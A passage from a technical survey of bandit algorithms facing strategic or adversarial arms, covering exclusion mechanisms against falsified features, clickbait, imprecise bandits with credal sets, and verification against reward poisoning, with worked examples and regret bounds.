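If no arm is honest, Braverman and colleagues' second mechanism still guarantees μ_s. The equilibrium of Esmaeili and colleagues' second-price version doesn't need truthful arms either, although Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe that version as reliant on them in their paper on debt-free reporting. A self-interested worker that always delivers 0.9 protects the learner as well as an honest one with that mean. Without an honest arm, however, the learner has no protection if the workers depart from the equilibrium. For example, UCB earns nothing if they all deliver nothing.

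## Arms that misdescribe themselves before they are chosen

A seller can misrepresent a product in its listing more easily than alter the product itself. If an arm can falsify only its description, the learner still observes a real but noisy reward after each pull. The learner can use these rewards as evidence that the description is false, and can punish lies without paying anyone.

### Features and weights

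In a linear contextual bandit, each arm has a list of d numbers in every round, known as its features or context. The arm's expected reward is the product of its feature vector x with a weight vector θ that all arms share:

⟨θ, x⟩ = θ_1·x_1 + … + θ_d·x_d.

The features change from round to round, because a product that suits one user may not suit the next. No single arm is best throughout, so regret compares the learner's choice with the best arm in each round.

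Suppose a marketplace describes products by how well they match a user's search and how fast they ship, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Match | Speed | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arm 2, true features | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Arm 2, false features | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 (promised) |

In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each arm privately sees its true features, can report any features up to a maximum length, and tries to get as many pulls as possible. The arm's promise is the reward that its reported features imply.

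### Why ordinary algorithms fail

A learner that knows the weights might always pull the arm that promises the highest reward, breaking ties at random. An arm that reports the best-looking features allowed then has at least a 1/K chance of being pulled in each round, whatever the other arms do. Since the K chances add up to 1, each arm's chance is exactly 1/K in equilibrium. The learner therefore does no better than choosing at random, which in the example loses 0.1 per round on average.

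Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this learner has linear regret in every equilibrium, except in trivial cases where choosing at random would already give low regret. The same holds for LinUCB, the standard algorithm for this problem, which estimates the weights by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The LinUCB result assumes that the arms know enough about the learner's past data to work out which features it would score highest. An existing algorithm for corrupted features also fails, because its regret bound grows with the total falsification and these arms can lie in every round.

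### Excluding arms that break their promises

The Greedy Grim Trigger Mechanism takes its name from a strategy in repeated games, in which a player cooperates until the other side defects and then never cooperates again. The learner knows the weights and pulls the arm with the highest promise among those still in play. After n pulls of an arm, it excludes that arm for good if

total promised > total received + 2√(n ln T).

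The last term allows for bad luck and is large enough that the learner excludes an honest arm with probability at most 1/T². If no arms are left, the learner stops and earns nothing.

Suppose there are a million users. Arm 2 is the better product for half of them and worse than an honest arm 1 by 0.2 for the other half. To win a user from the second half, arm 2 has to exaggerate by slightly more than 0.2. The table shows what it gets if the noise averages out.

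| Arm 2's strategy | Pulls |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 500,000 |
| Exaggerates for every user in the second half | about 5,500, then excluded |
| Exaggerates as often as the test allows | about 527,000 |

The tolerance grows with the number of pulls, so it allows more total misreporting from an arm with a long honest record. But it grows only as √n, and the possible gain here is about 5% of what the arm would earn anyway.

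Like S-SE's threat to stop the game, excluding arm 2 also hurts the learner, because the learner can no longer show that arm to the users it suits best.

### The two guarantees

With high probability, an arm can exaggerate by a total of at most about 4√(n ln T) before the learner excludes it, even if the noise is in its favor. Each pull it takes from a better, honest arm requires it to exaggerate by at least the gap Δ between them. An arm that lies while all others are honest therefore gains at most about 4√(T ln T)/Δ pulls. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that truth-telling is an approximate equilibrium, in which no arm can gain more than order √T pulls by deviating, up to logarithmic factors. If all arms are honest, the learner's regret is at most 1/T, since it knows the weights and can go wrong only by excluding an arm because of unlucky noise.

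Their other theorem covers every equilibrium, including those in which arms lie. The regret is then at most of order

K²·√(KT log T).

If the best arm for a round is still eligible, the chosen arm's reported value is at least the best arm's true value, so the learner loses at most the amount by which the chosen arm overstated its value. These losses total at most 4√(KT ln T) over all arms and rounds.

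The larger part of the bound comes from rounds whose best arm the learner has already excluded. An honest arm would lose at most order √(KT log T) pulls to lying arms, and in equilibrium no arm does worse than it would by being honest, so every arm gets nearly as many pulls as there are rounds in which it is best. That leaves at most order K√(KT log T) extra pulls for any one arm. An arm excluded early would need these extra pulls to make up for the rounds it misses, so it can miss at most order K√(KT log T) of the rounds in which it is best. Multiplying by the K arms gives the bound.

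With ten arms and a million rounds, K²√(KT ln T) is about 1.2 million, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative. Kleine Buening and colleagues believe that the factor K² is an artifact of the proof. Both theorems also treat the smallest gap as a constant. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.2, an arm could get twenty times as many pulls with the same total exaggeration.

If rewards have no noise, the learner can make honesty exactly optimal for the arms. The learner excludes an arm the first time the arm's reward differs from its promise, and chooses at random among the remaining arms in the last K + 1 rounds. A lie gains an arm at most one pull before exclusion, while an honest arm can expect at least (K + 1)/K pulls in the final rounds. With noise, the learner cannot detect a single false promise, and Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that no low-regret algorithm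 can make honesty exactly optimal.

### A lie that balances out

The mechanism compares totals, so an arm can hide an exaggeration in one round by understating its value in another. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with an arm whose value alternates between 0 and 1 but who always reports 1/2. The only other arm reports truthfully and is always worth 1/4. In a second scenario, the first arm really is worth 1/2 in every round.

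All rewards are 0 or 1. If the arm's value alternated, a learner could recognize the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 in its rewards. If a coin toss sets the value in each round instead, the arm's reports and rewards have the same distribution in both worlds.

| | Loss per pull of arm 1 | Loss per pull of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 is worth 0 or 1 and reports 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Arm 1 is worth 1/2 and honest | 0 | 1/4 |

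To have low regret in the second world, the learner must pull arm 1 in almost every round. It then does the same in the first world because, as in the general argument with two indistinguishable worlds, no test on the reports and rewards can tell the two apart. In the first world, arm 1 is best in only half of the rounds. In the other half it is worth 0 when the learner could have had 1/4, so the learner loses about T/8 in total.

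Both theorems therefore have to assume that an arm never promises less than it is worth. All misreports are then exaggerations, which add up and can't cancel out. In the example given by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the arm doubles its pulls by understating its value in the good rounds, though they call the assumption intuitive because an arm seems to have no reason to look worse than it is. The theorems' claims about "every equilibrium" thus cover only equilibria among arms that never understate their value.

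The learner could detect this lie if it knew more about the noise. For example, if all rewards had normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, the rewards of an arm that switches between 0 and 1 would have a variance of 1.25 around the promised 1/2, while an honest arm's would have a variance of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest excluding arms whose variance is wrong, but they have not analysed such a mechanism.

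### When the learner doesn't know the weights

Usually the learner has to estimate the weights from the reported features and the rewards. False features can push this estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM) works without an accurate estimate of the weights, because the learner only needs to predict rewards.

The learner runs a separate regression for each arm. Suppose arm 2 always reports twice its true features. The learner then estimates weights half as large as the true ones, so its reward predictions are still correct and the arm gains almost nothing by lying. Only an arm that exaggerates by different amounts in different rounds can distort the learner's choices, and its rewards will then tend to fall short of the predictions.

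For reported features x, let θ̂_i be arm i's estimated weights and w_i(x) the uncertainty of the prediction, which shrinks as the learner collects data on similar reports from that arm. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It pulls the arm with the highest optimistic prediction, ⟨θ̂_i, x⟩ + w_i(x), among those still in play.
2. It adds the pessimistic prediction, ⟨θ̂_i, x⟩ − w_i(x), to that arm's running total.
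3. It excludes the arm if this total exceeds the rewards received by more than 2√(n ln T).

The running total uses the estimate from the time of each pull. Recalculating old predictions with the latest estimate would make the test useless, because regression fits the weights to the past rewards.

Separate regressions prevent one arm's lies from getting another arm excluded, and stop a group of arms from manipulating a shared estimate. But the learner then can't use what it learns from one arm to judge another. With honest arms, the regret is of order d√(KT), up to logarithmic factors, compared with d√T for the best ordinary algorithms. Honesty is again an approximate equilibrium, and no arm can gain more than order d√(KT) pulls by lying. In every equilibrium, the regret is at most of order dK²√(KT). These results require that an arm's optimistic prediction never falls below its true expected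 reward, which is the counterpart of the rule against understating.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested OptGTM against LinUCB with five arms and five features. The arms faced each algorithm for 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds, and after each epoch every arm adjusted its features in the direction that promised more pulls. Averaged over ten runs, LinUCB had the lower regret at first, when all arms were honest, but it got steadily worse and ended up almost as bad as random choice. OptGTM's regret stayed about the same throughout. The arms still falsified their features under OptGTM, but this had little effect on its choices.

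At this size, dK²√(KT) is about 28,000 even without the logarithms, nearly three times the number of rounds. OptGTM therefore did far better than its theorem guarantees, but the arms followed a simple learning rule and may not have found the lies that would have helped them most.

### Headlines that attract too many clicks

Sometimes the learner wants an arm to make itself look attractive, within limits. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study arms that choose a headline or thumbnail before the first round. This fixes arm i's click rate s_i, the probability that a user clicks when the learner shows the arm. After a click, the learner observes a reward with mean μ_i, which the arm can't change. Arms want clicks, while the learner wants clicks that lead to satisfied users. One possible utility for the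 learner is

u(s, μ) = sμ − λ(s − μ)²,

where λ sets the penalty for a mismatch between the headline and the content. For λ = 5 and an arm with μ = 0.8, the learner's utility per round is as follows.

| Click rate | Learner's utility |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.640 |
| 0.88 | 0.672 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 |

The learner prefers a click rate of 0.88, or in general (1 + 1/(2λ))μ, but the arm prefers 1. Knowing all the values in advance doesn't solve this. If the learner always shows the arm with the highest μ, that arm raises its click rate to 1. If the learner instead shows the arm with the highest utility, and the runner-up has μ = 0.7, the runner-up can offer at most about 0.51. The best arm still wins with a click rate of 1, which gives the learner 0.6. Either way, the learner loses 0.072 per round, or 72,000 over a million rounds. (The paper puts the loss at 0.1 or more, but its own formula gives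 0.072.)

UCB-S, the paper's algorithm, adds a threat of exclusion. It displays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on μ and excludes an arm once the data show that its click rate differs from the learner's desired rate. If every arm is excluded, it picks among all of them at random. In every equilibrium, arm i's click rate is within order max{Δ_i, √(K/T)} of the desired rate, up to logarithms, where Δ_i is the gap between its μ and the highest μ. The best arm must therefore keep its click rate close to 0.88, while weaker arms can deviate more.

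The regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, in every equilibrium. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, which holds even if the arms settle on the equilibrium that is best for the learner. The upper bound has no factor of K², unlike the bounds for the grim trigger mechanisms. The problem is easier here because each arm chooses one number for the whole game and the learner can measure it directly from the clicks, whereas an arm that reports new features in every round can choose when to lie.

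### Testing an arm against the other arms' data

OptGTM judges each arm only by its own record. To test an arm, the algorithm in *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the reward function from all the other arms' data and predicts what the arm should have produced with the features it reported. It excludes the arm if the pessimistic predictions add up to more than the arm's rewards plus an allowance for noise. The idea of testing an arm against the other arms' data comes from auctions in which a bidder's price depends only on the other bids.

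An arm that always doubles its features passes OptGTM's test but can fail this one, because the learner can infer the true weights from the other arms' data. The learner can also use its latest estimate for the whole test, since that estimate isn't based on the arm's own data.

COBRA chooses arms with an ordinary algorithm such as LinUCB that pools data from all arms. Before pulling an arm, it recalculates the optimistic prediction of that arm's reward without the arm's own data. If including that data makes the prediction higher, the learner considers the next arm instead. With honest arms, COBRA's regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, so it avoids OptGTM's extra factor of √K. The method also works for non-linear rewards, as long as the learner has valid confidence bounds for its predictions.

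If arms exaggerate, the regret bound becomes

C·d√T + √(KT),

up to logarithmic factors. C measures how much less certain the learner's predictions can become when it leaves out one arm's data. Suppose only one restaurant on a platform serves sushi, and the learner has sent it 10,000 users. In a regression with a standard penalty of 1, leaving out that restaurant's data makes the prediction for sushi about 100 times less certain, so C is about √T. The regret bound is then of order dT, which is no guarantee at all. If other restaurants had served sushi to another 10,000 users, C would be only about 1.4.

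Verma and colleagues show that a test of this kind can't avoid the problem. In their counterexample, the liar's features are unlike any other arm's. The liar reports features that should be worth 1, and the learner's estimate for those features falls to 1/4. The liar gains a number of pulls proportional to T.

The bound also assumes that the learner's optimistic prediction for the reported features is never below what those features would really be worth. This holds with high probability if all arms are honest, but it fails in the counterexample, and the learner can't check it in advance. To show that honesty is an approximate equilibrium, Verma and colleagues must also assume that the learner excludes no honest arm. A lying arm's reports enter the estimates that the learner uses to test the other arms, so they could make an honest arm appear dishonest.

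The experiments used five arms and ten features and were repeated 20 times. When one arm exaggerated, COBRA had lower regret than OptGTM, LinUCB and a linear version of Thompson sampling, whether the reward was linear in the features or a squared function of them. COBRA's regret rose as the exaggeration increased. When all arms were honest, it matched LinUCB and Thompson sampling and beat OptGTM. These tests suit COBRA well, because all arms drew their true features from the same distribution, so every arm had rivals with similar features.

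### Finding the best arm from false profiles

*MESHA* models hiring as a linear bandit in which the learner only has to identify the best arm. Each of K applicants has fixed true features but can submit a false profile. The learner hires one applicant after T interviews, and each applicant wants to maximize their own chance of being hired.

The algorithm uses sequential halving, which divides the interviews equally among about log₂ K epochs. With 8 applicants and 240 interviews, each applicant gets 10 interviews in the first epoch, the 4 survivors get 20 each in the second, and the last 2 get 40 each in the third. After each epoch, the learner runs a separate regression for each applicant on that epoch's data. It excludes anyone whose profile predicts a clearly higher reward than the interviews produced, then keeps the top half by predicted reward.

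Every applicant gets the same number of interviews because false features can exploit a learner that uses them to decide whom to interview. The best ordinary algorithms for this problem plan their pulls this way, pulling an arm less if they can learn about it from others. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0, the best applicant honestly reports (0.5, 0), and two rivals worth 0.45 each report (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1). The best applicant's profile is a scaled-down mixture of the other two, so the learner interviews only the rivals. Their results fit weights of 0.5 and 0, which predict 0.45 for each rival and 0.25 for the best applicant. The rivals pass the test, and the learner rejects the best applicant without an interview.

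*MESHA* calls this a starvation attack and proves that it works whenever the best arm's reported features are such a mixture. In the paper's example, the best arm also reports false features that hurt it, but the example above shows that the attack works even when the best arm reports truthfully.

In every equilibrium, the probability that the learner hires someone at least ζ worse than the best applicant is at most

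(⌈log₂ K⌉² / T) · exp( −Tζ² / (18·K·d²·log²(1 + T/⌈log₂ K⌉)) ).

This falls almost exponentially with T, but the theorem applies only if ζ is at least 12d·√(K log₂ K)·log(1 + T)/√T. With 8 applicants, 3 features and ζ = 0.1, this condition requires about 1.4 billion interviews.

The experiments used far fewer. The table shows how often each algorithm failed to pick the best of 8 arms with 3 features. Sequential halving and successive rejects ignore the features and use only average rewards.

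| Algorithm | 60 pulls | 800 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| MESHA | 12.1% | 3.7% |
| Sequential halving | 31.8% | 5.0% |
| Successive rejects | 36.2% | 3.8% |
| OptGTM | 17.4% | 3.0% |
| Feature-based planning, false features | 81.6% | 100% |
| Feature-based planning, true features | 5.2% | 1.8% |

The paper's text gives higher failure rates for MESHA in the same test, 18.8% and 5.6%, which would make it slightly worse than OptGTM at both ends.

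MESHA's lead over sequential halving is also partly due to the profiles used in the test. If an arm reports the same vector x every time, MESHA's estimate is the arm's average reward multiplied by n|x|²/(λ + n|x|²), where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled and λ is the regression's penalty, set to 1.35 here. Arms that report longer vectors therefore look better. The best arm's vector had a length of 1.85, compared with 0.94 for the runner-up. With 60 pulls in total, each arm gets 2 in the first epoch, so the best arm's mean of 0.52 gives an estimate of about 0.43, while the runner-up's mean of 0.49 gives only 0.28. The runner-up could have raised its estimate by reporting a longer vector. If every arm reported a vector of the same length, MESHA would rank them by average reward alone.

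In a test with 64 arms and 1,500 pulls, MESHA failed in 20% of runs with 3 features and 36% with 24, while OptGTM failed in 32% and 46%, respectively. OptGTM has a different goal, since it tries to earn rewards along the way. With 6 features, MESHA failed slightly more often than successive rejects for 16 arms (22.2% against 21.4%) and less often for 64 (42.6% against 47.2%).

*MESHA* also criticizes OptGTM's theory for assuming that some set of weights turns each arm's false features into its true expected rewards, which would make the exclusion test unnecessary. But in their main theorems, Kleine Buening and colleagues use that condition only for honest arms, where it is automatically true. They assume it for all arms only in a separate result, where it improves the bound for every equilibrium to order d√(KT). Their main theorems do require that dishonest arms never understate their value.

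### What each method needs

| Method | What the learner must know | What the guarantee assumes | Guarantee, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger with known weights | the weights | no understating; constant gaps | regret K²√(KT) |
| OptGTM | limits on the size of weights and features | no understating; constant gaps | regret dK²√(KT) |
| UCB-S | which click rate it wants for each μ | each arm sets its click rate once | regret √(KT) |
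| COBRA | valid confidence bounds for honest data | no understating; similar rivals; optimistic predictions stay high enough | regret C·d√T + √(KT) |
| MESHA | the tolerance ζ | fixed true features; a very large T | small chance of a bad choice |

The guarantees for OptGTM, UCB-S and MESHA hold for arms in equilibrium. COBRA's regret bound doesn't require an equilibrium, but its other assumptions are harder to verify. The choice between OptGTM and COBRA depends mainly on a platform's sellers. If many of them offer similar products, COBRA can pool their data and detect even a consistent exaggeration. OptGTM is safer if each product is unusual, because then only the seller's own record is informative.

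All five methods rely on rewards that the arms can't manipulate. A seller that falsifies its listing and buys reviews to match can pass any of these tests, unless the learner can check the reviews independently.

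## Arms free to choose any reward distribution from a set

Second-price rules and exclusion tests work because arms want money or pulls. But an arm may perform badly out of spite or carelessness, or for reasons the learner can't guess. Another kind of guarantee assumes nothing about motives and restricts only the rewards each arm can deliver.

The model comes from Kosoy's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which Kosoy (2025) developed into a journal article, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits: Representing Irreducible Uncertainty as a Zero-Sum Game*. Each arm has a fixed credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes (convex means the set contains every mixture of its members). In each round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far picks any distribution from that arm's set. The learner then sees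 an outcome drawn from this distribution. An arm's worst-case mean is the lowest expected reward its set allows, and the benchmark for regret over T rounds is T times the highest worst-case mean.

Kosoy writes about ambiguity and zero-sum games and treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for whatever is too hard to model. Kosoy does not discuss lying, but the results can be applied to a deceitful arm that varies what it really delivers. They do not apply to an arm that fakes the observation, because the learner calculates its reward from the outcome it sees. The argument with two indistinguishable worlds still applies to faked outcomes.

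### A lure and a drop

Suppose arm A can deliver any mean reward from 0.3 to 0.9, and arm B any mean from 0.5 to 0.6. Their worst-case means are 0.3 and 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.5 per round. Arm A can deliver 0.9 for a while to attract the learner, then drop to 0.3. The table shows the total reward over a million rounds if B always delivers 0.5.

| What A delivers | Always pulling A | Always pulling B | Best arm in every round |
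|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 throughout | 300,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.9 throughout | 900,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| 0.9 for a third of the game, then 0.3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 633,000 |

The benchmark is 500,000 in every row, so a learner with low regret can't end up with close to 300,000, no matter how A times its good and bad rounds. A may switch between them any number of times, unlike an adversary with a corruption budget.

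The learner can lose everything it gained from the lure and still have no regret. In the last row, it is about 133,000 ahead of the benchmark when A stops delivering 0.9, and it loses this whole lead if it stays with A. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the learner gets any of A's good rewards. A learner that knew both sets could always pull B and have no regret, even if A delivered 0.9 throughout.

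Only B's minimum of 0.5 protects the learner. If every arm can withhold its entire reward, every worst-case mean is 0, and the learner has no regret even when a cartel gives it nothing. The benchmark is useful only if something, such as honesty or an enforceable contract, keeps at least one arm's mean reward from falling below some positive level.

With two arms, the learner can use EXP3, an existing algorithm, without knowing the sets. EXP3 earns at least about 0.5T here, just as it would if B were an honest arm with a mean of 0.5. It also earns almost as much as the best arm in hindsight, so it would collect nearly 900,000 in the second row. Kosoy leaves problems with few arms to such algorithms and studies those with too many arms to try one by one.

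### Learning the sets from equations

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. An arm is a choice of how long each light stays red or green, so there are infinitely many arms. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the city doesn't know this average. They split these trips between the beach and the cinema however they like, and may even react to the lights. The city wants the settings with the shortest expected waiting time under the worst possible split.

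In general, a hypothesis is a vector θ of unknown numbers. It allows arm x to produce any distribution whose mean outcome m solves the equations

F(x, θ, m) = 0,

which are linear in θ and in m. The learner knows F but not θ. In the traffic example, one equation states that the average trips to the beach and to the cinema add up to an unknown constant. If v(x) is the worst-case mean of arm x under the true θ, the regret is

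R(T) = T · max over arms of v(x) − min over adversaries of E[ total reward ].

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise UCB"), works as follows:

1. The learner starts with every hypothesis in the class as a candidate.
2. It finds the candidate that promises the highest worst-case mean and pulls the arm that achieves it.
3. It keeps pulling this arm and tracks the average outcome. For each candidate, it calculates the distance to the nearest parameters that would fit this average exactly.
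4. After n pulls, it stops if the largest distance is at least 2(D_Z + 1)η/√n, where D_Z is the dimension of θ and η is an allowance for noise.
5. It drops every candidate whose distance is more than η/√n, then returns to step 2.

The true hypothesis almost certainly remains in the set after step 5, so the reward guaranteed under the most optimistic candidate is at least the true benchmark. If that candidate allows the average outcome, the learner has earned at least the guaranteed reward and has no regret. If the average reward is lower, the outcomes contradict the candidate, and the learner soon has enough evidence to narrow the set. Each return to step 2 makes the set much thinner in some direction. This can happen only about D_Z² times, up to logarithmic factors, before the remaining candidates differ too little to matter.

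### What the bound depends on

With η of the right size, the regret of IUCB is at most of order

R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T / S + D_Z² · C,

up to logarithmic factors. Here D_W is the number of equations, and C is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. R is large if the equations react much more strongly to some changes in θ than to others.

S is the sine of the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the outcome space. For example, suppose outcomes lie in a disc of radius 1, an equation fixes the mean of the first coordinate at h, and the reward is the second coordinate. The worst-case mean is then −√(1 − h²). If h is 0.60, this is −0.80, and an error of 0.01 in h changes it by less than 0.01. If h is 0.99, the worst-case mean is −0.14, but at h = 0.98 it is −0.20. At h = 0.99, the line of solutions is nearly tangent to the edge of the disc,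 so S is only about 0.14 and small errors in the equation cause large errors in the worst-case mean.

The bound can be very weak in practice. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month to control three symptoms. Two of the symptoms follow known formulas with five unknown numbers, while the third can behave in any way. Kosoy calculates that S = 1, R is at most 12, D_Z = 10 and D_W = 5. Without constants and logarithms, the main term of the bound is about 4,600√T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T anyway, and this term is less than T only after about 21 million months.

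Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Kosoy reports that the thesis gives examples whose lower bounds rule out any power-law bound independent of R or of S. Whether D_W has to appear is an open question. The factor D_Z² is larger than necessary in at least one special case, ordinary linear bandits, where each arm's mean reward is fixed and existing algorithms achieve regret of order D_Z√T. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) uses the same special case to show that no learner can improve on the rate √T.

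### Why equations are easier to learn than minimums

The most natural promise for an arm is to deliver at least a certain amount, but this is an inequality, which IUCB's theorem doesn't cover. If the learner sees only a reward, an equation can either fix the reward's mean exactly or leave it unconstrained. Equations can produce a range like A's 0.3 to 0.9 only when the outcome has several parts, such as the trips to the beach and the cinema. Kosoy found that simple examples with inequalities often have poor regret bounds.

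Two toy models by Kosoy, both without noise, show why. In the first, a hypothesis h is a vector with d entries, and it allows an outcome of an arm only if the two satisfy an equation that is linear in h. The learner always follows the most optimistic hypothesis that no outcome has contradicted. If the reward is at least what this hypothesis guarantees, it is also at least the true benchmark, so the learner has made no mistake. If the reward is lower, the hypothesis and the outcome don't satisfy the equation. The true hypothesis does satisfy it for this outcome, so the remaining candidates lie in a space with at least one fewer dimension. The learner can therefore make at most d mistakes, however long the game lasts.

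In the second model, arms and hypotheses are vectors of length 1 with d + 1 entries. The learner sees only the reward. Under hypothesis h, arm a yields a reward of at least ⟨h, a⟩, so the best arm is h, with a reward of at least 1. The adversary gives a reward of 1 − ε on every arm for which the hypothesis allows it, which is every arm except those very close to h. A reward of 1 − ε therefore rules out only the hypotheses within a distance of about √(2ε) from the chosen arm.

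The sphere has at least on the order of ε^(−d/2) such small regions, and the learner has to search them one by one. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, each pull rules out less than a billionth of the sphere. Over T rounds, the adversary can choose ε of order T^(−2/d), so the regret is at least of order T^(1−2/d), which is T^0.8 for d = 10 and T^0.98 for d = 100.

An equation is informative because rewards that are too high contradict it, as do rewards that are too low. If rewards only have to meet a minimum, the adversary can give higher rewards than required to make a mediocre arm look no worse than its neighbours.

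### A better rate from a betting market

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improve the bound for the linear model to order

D_Z · (1/S + 1) · R · √(D_W · T),

up to logarithms. The regret now grows in proportion to D_Z instead of D_Z². In the medical example, with doses limited to a finite number of levels, the main term falls from about 4,600√T to about 540√T, again without constants.

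Their learner predicts each arm's outcomes with a simulated prediction market. If the class of hypotheses is finite, each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's prediction whenever it lies outside the set that the hypothesis allows. The learner sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the predictions kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than this total, which is impossible. For an infinite class, the learner uses finitely many slightly enlarged hypotheses that together cover the class.

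This isn't enough to prevent a lure. Suppose one true hypothesis is that an arm delivers at least 0.7. If the arm delivers 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but always too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the predicted reward is higher than the actual one. This limits the total overestimate to order √T. The learner then chooses arms at random, with probabilities that balance the expected loss against how well the arms distinguish between hypotheses.

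Appel and Kosoy also note that several hypotheses can be true at once. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis in its class must earn about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose the class in the earlier example also contains the hypothesis that A always delivers at least 0.8. If A delivers 0.9 throughout, this hypothesis is true, and the learner must earn about 0.8 rather than B's 0.5. If A ever drops to 0.3, the hypothesis is false and the benchmark returns to 0.5. A larger class thus lets the learner benefit more from an arm that performs well throughout, but takes longer to learn.

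### The cost of computing the choice

Appel and Kosoy don't address how long their algorithm takes to run, and Kosoy leaves the same question open for IUCB. Kosoy and Pathak give the first polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T, up to logarithms, for a case of the linear model. In that case, the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and the reward r is linear in both.

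This learner gives each arm x the score

min over outcomes y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ],

where p is small if the pair (x, y) resembles what the learner has already seen and large if it doesn't. The penalty makes the score optimistic, because bad outcomes count less if the learner has no evidence that they can happen. The learner pulls the arm with the highest score until n · p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where ȳ is the average of the n outcomes since it chose this arm. It then updates p and chooses again.

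The learner soon makes an update when an arm starts to deliver unfamiliar outcomes, but it can keep playing an arm that behaves as expected for a long time. There are about log T updates. Up to logarithms, each update adds at most order λ to the regret and each round adds order 1/λ, so setting λ to about √T gives total regret of order √T.

Small changes to the model make the problem NP-hard. One is to let the possible mean outcomes form a simplex, which is the natural way to describe an outcome with finitely many possible values, such as a star rating. Another is to let the set of arms be a general polytope instead of a ball. In both cases, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis couldn't find the arm with the best worst-case reward in polynomial time, unless P = NP. This difficulty disappears with a short list of sellers or contractors, because EXP3 needs only one weight per arm.

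## Checking reports against independent evidence

A platform that doubts its restaurant reviews can send a mystery diner. Similarly, if a learner can sometimes observe a true reward that nobody can falsify, regret guarantees no longer require a limit on the total amount of misreporting. In the two-world example, sixty true rewards were enough to show that arm 2 was misreporting.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study an attacker who sees each pull and can change its reward to any value between 0 and 1, in any number of rounds. In any round, the learner can accept a penalty to see the true reward instead. Regret is calculated from the true rewards and excludes these penalties.

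Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, is explore-then-commit with a check on every exploratory pull. The learner explores until its chance of choosing the wrong arm is at most 1/T, then pulls the chosen arm from then on and ignores the reported rewards. The attacker has no influence because false rewards never enter an average. The expected number of checks is of order Σ ln T / Δ_i² over the worse arms, and the regret is of order Σ ln T / Δ_i, as for UCB without an attacker.

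### How many checks a learner needs

Suppose two arms have means of 0.5 and 0.3. A learner that knew the gap Δ could check each arm n times and keep the one with the higher average. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would choose wrongly with probability at most e^(−nΔ²). For that bound to be at most 1/T, n must be at least ln T / Δ², which is 231 for T = 10,000. The learner therefore needs 462 checks across both arms, and its regret is about 46.

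If the gap is unknown, the learner can apply successive elimination to checked rewards. With the bonus √(2 ln T / n) used earlier, it drops the worse arm after checking each arm about 1,842 times.

Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the game ends. Rangi and colleagues therefore also design Secure-UCB, which computes its indices from checked rewards only, with a bonus of √(400 ln T / n_i), where n_i counts the checks of arm i. After choosing an arm, it checks the reward if n_i is at most 1200 ln T / Δ̂², where Δ̂ is a cautious estimate of the smallest gap. Otherwise it discards the reward. Both algorithms have the same rates, but Secure-UCB's constants are very large. When T = 10,000, the threshold is at least 11,052 because Δ̂ can't exceed 1, so the learner checks the reward in every round.

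The table gives the number of checks for the two arms above, assuming that the averages match the means.

| Method | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exploration, known gap | 462 | 692 |
| Successive elimination, unknown gap | about 3,700 | about 5,500 |
| Secure-UCB | 10,000 | about 660,000 |

Any method needs at least order log T checks to keep its regret logarithmic. Rangi and colleagues prove this with an attacker who turns every unchecked reward into 0, so the learner gets information only from the checks. After n checks, the learner still picks the wrong arm with probability of about e^(−cn), where c depends on how different the arms' rewards are. If it keeps playing that arm, its regret is of order T, so n has to be about (log T)/c to keep the expected regret small.

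Cooperating learners can share the results of their checks. In *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026), each learner can recommend an arm to the others, along with a confidence interval based only on checked rewards. The team then needs on the order of K log T / Δ² checks in total, where Δ is the smallest gap, even if the total corruption grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

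### When the number of checks is fixed

The logarithmic count depends on the gaps staying fixed as T grows. If the learner has only m checks, some set of arms has gaps too small for m checks to detect. Rangi and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is then at least of order T√(K/m). To recover the usual √(KT), the learner would have to check a constant share of all rounds. If each check counts as one unit of lost reward, the smallest worst-case sum of regret and checks is of order T^(2/3).

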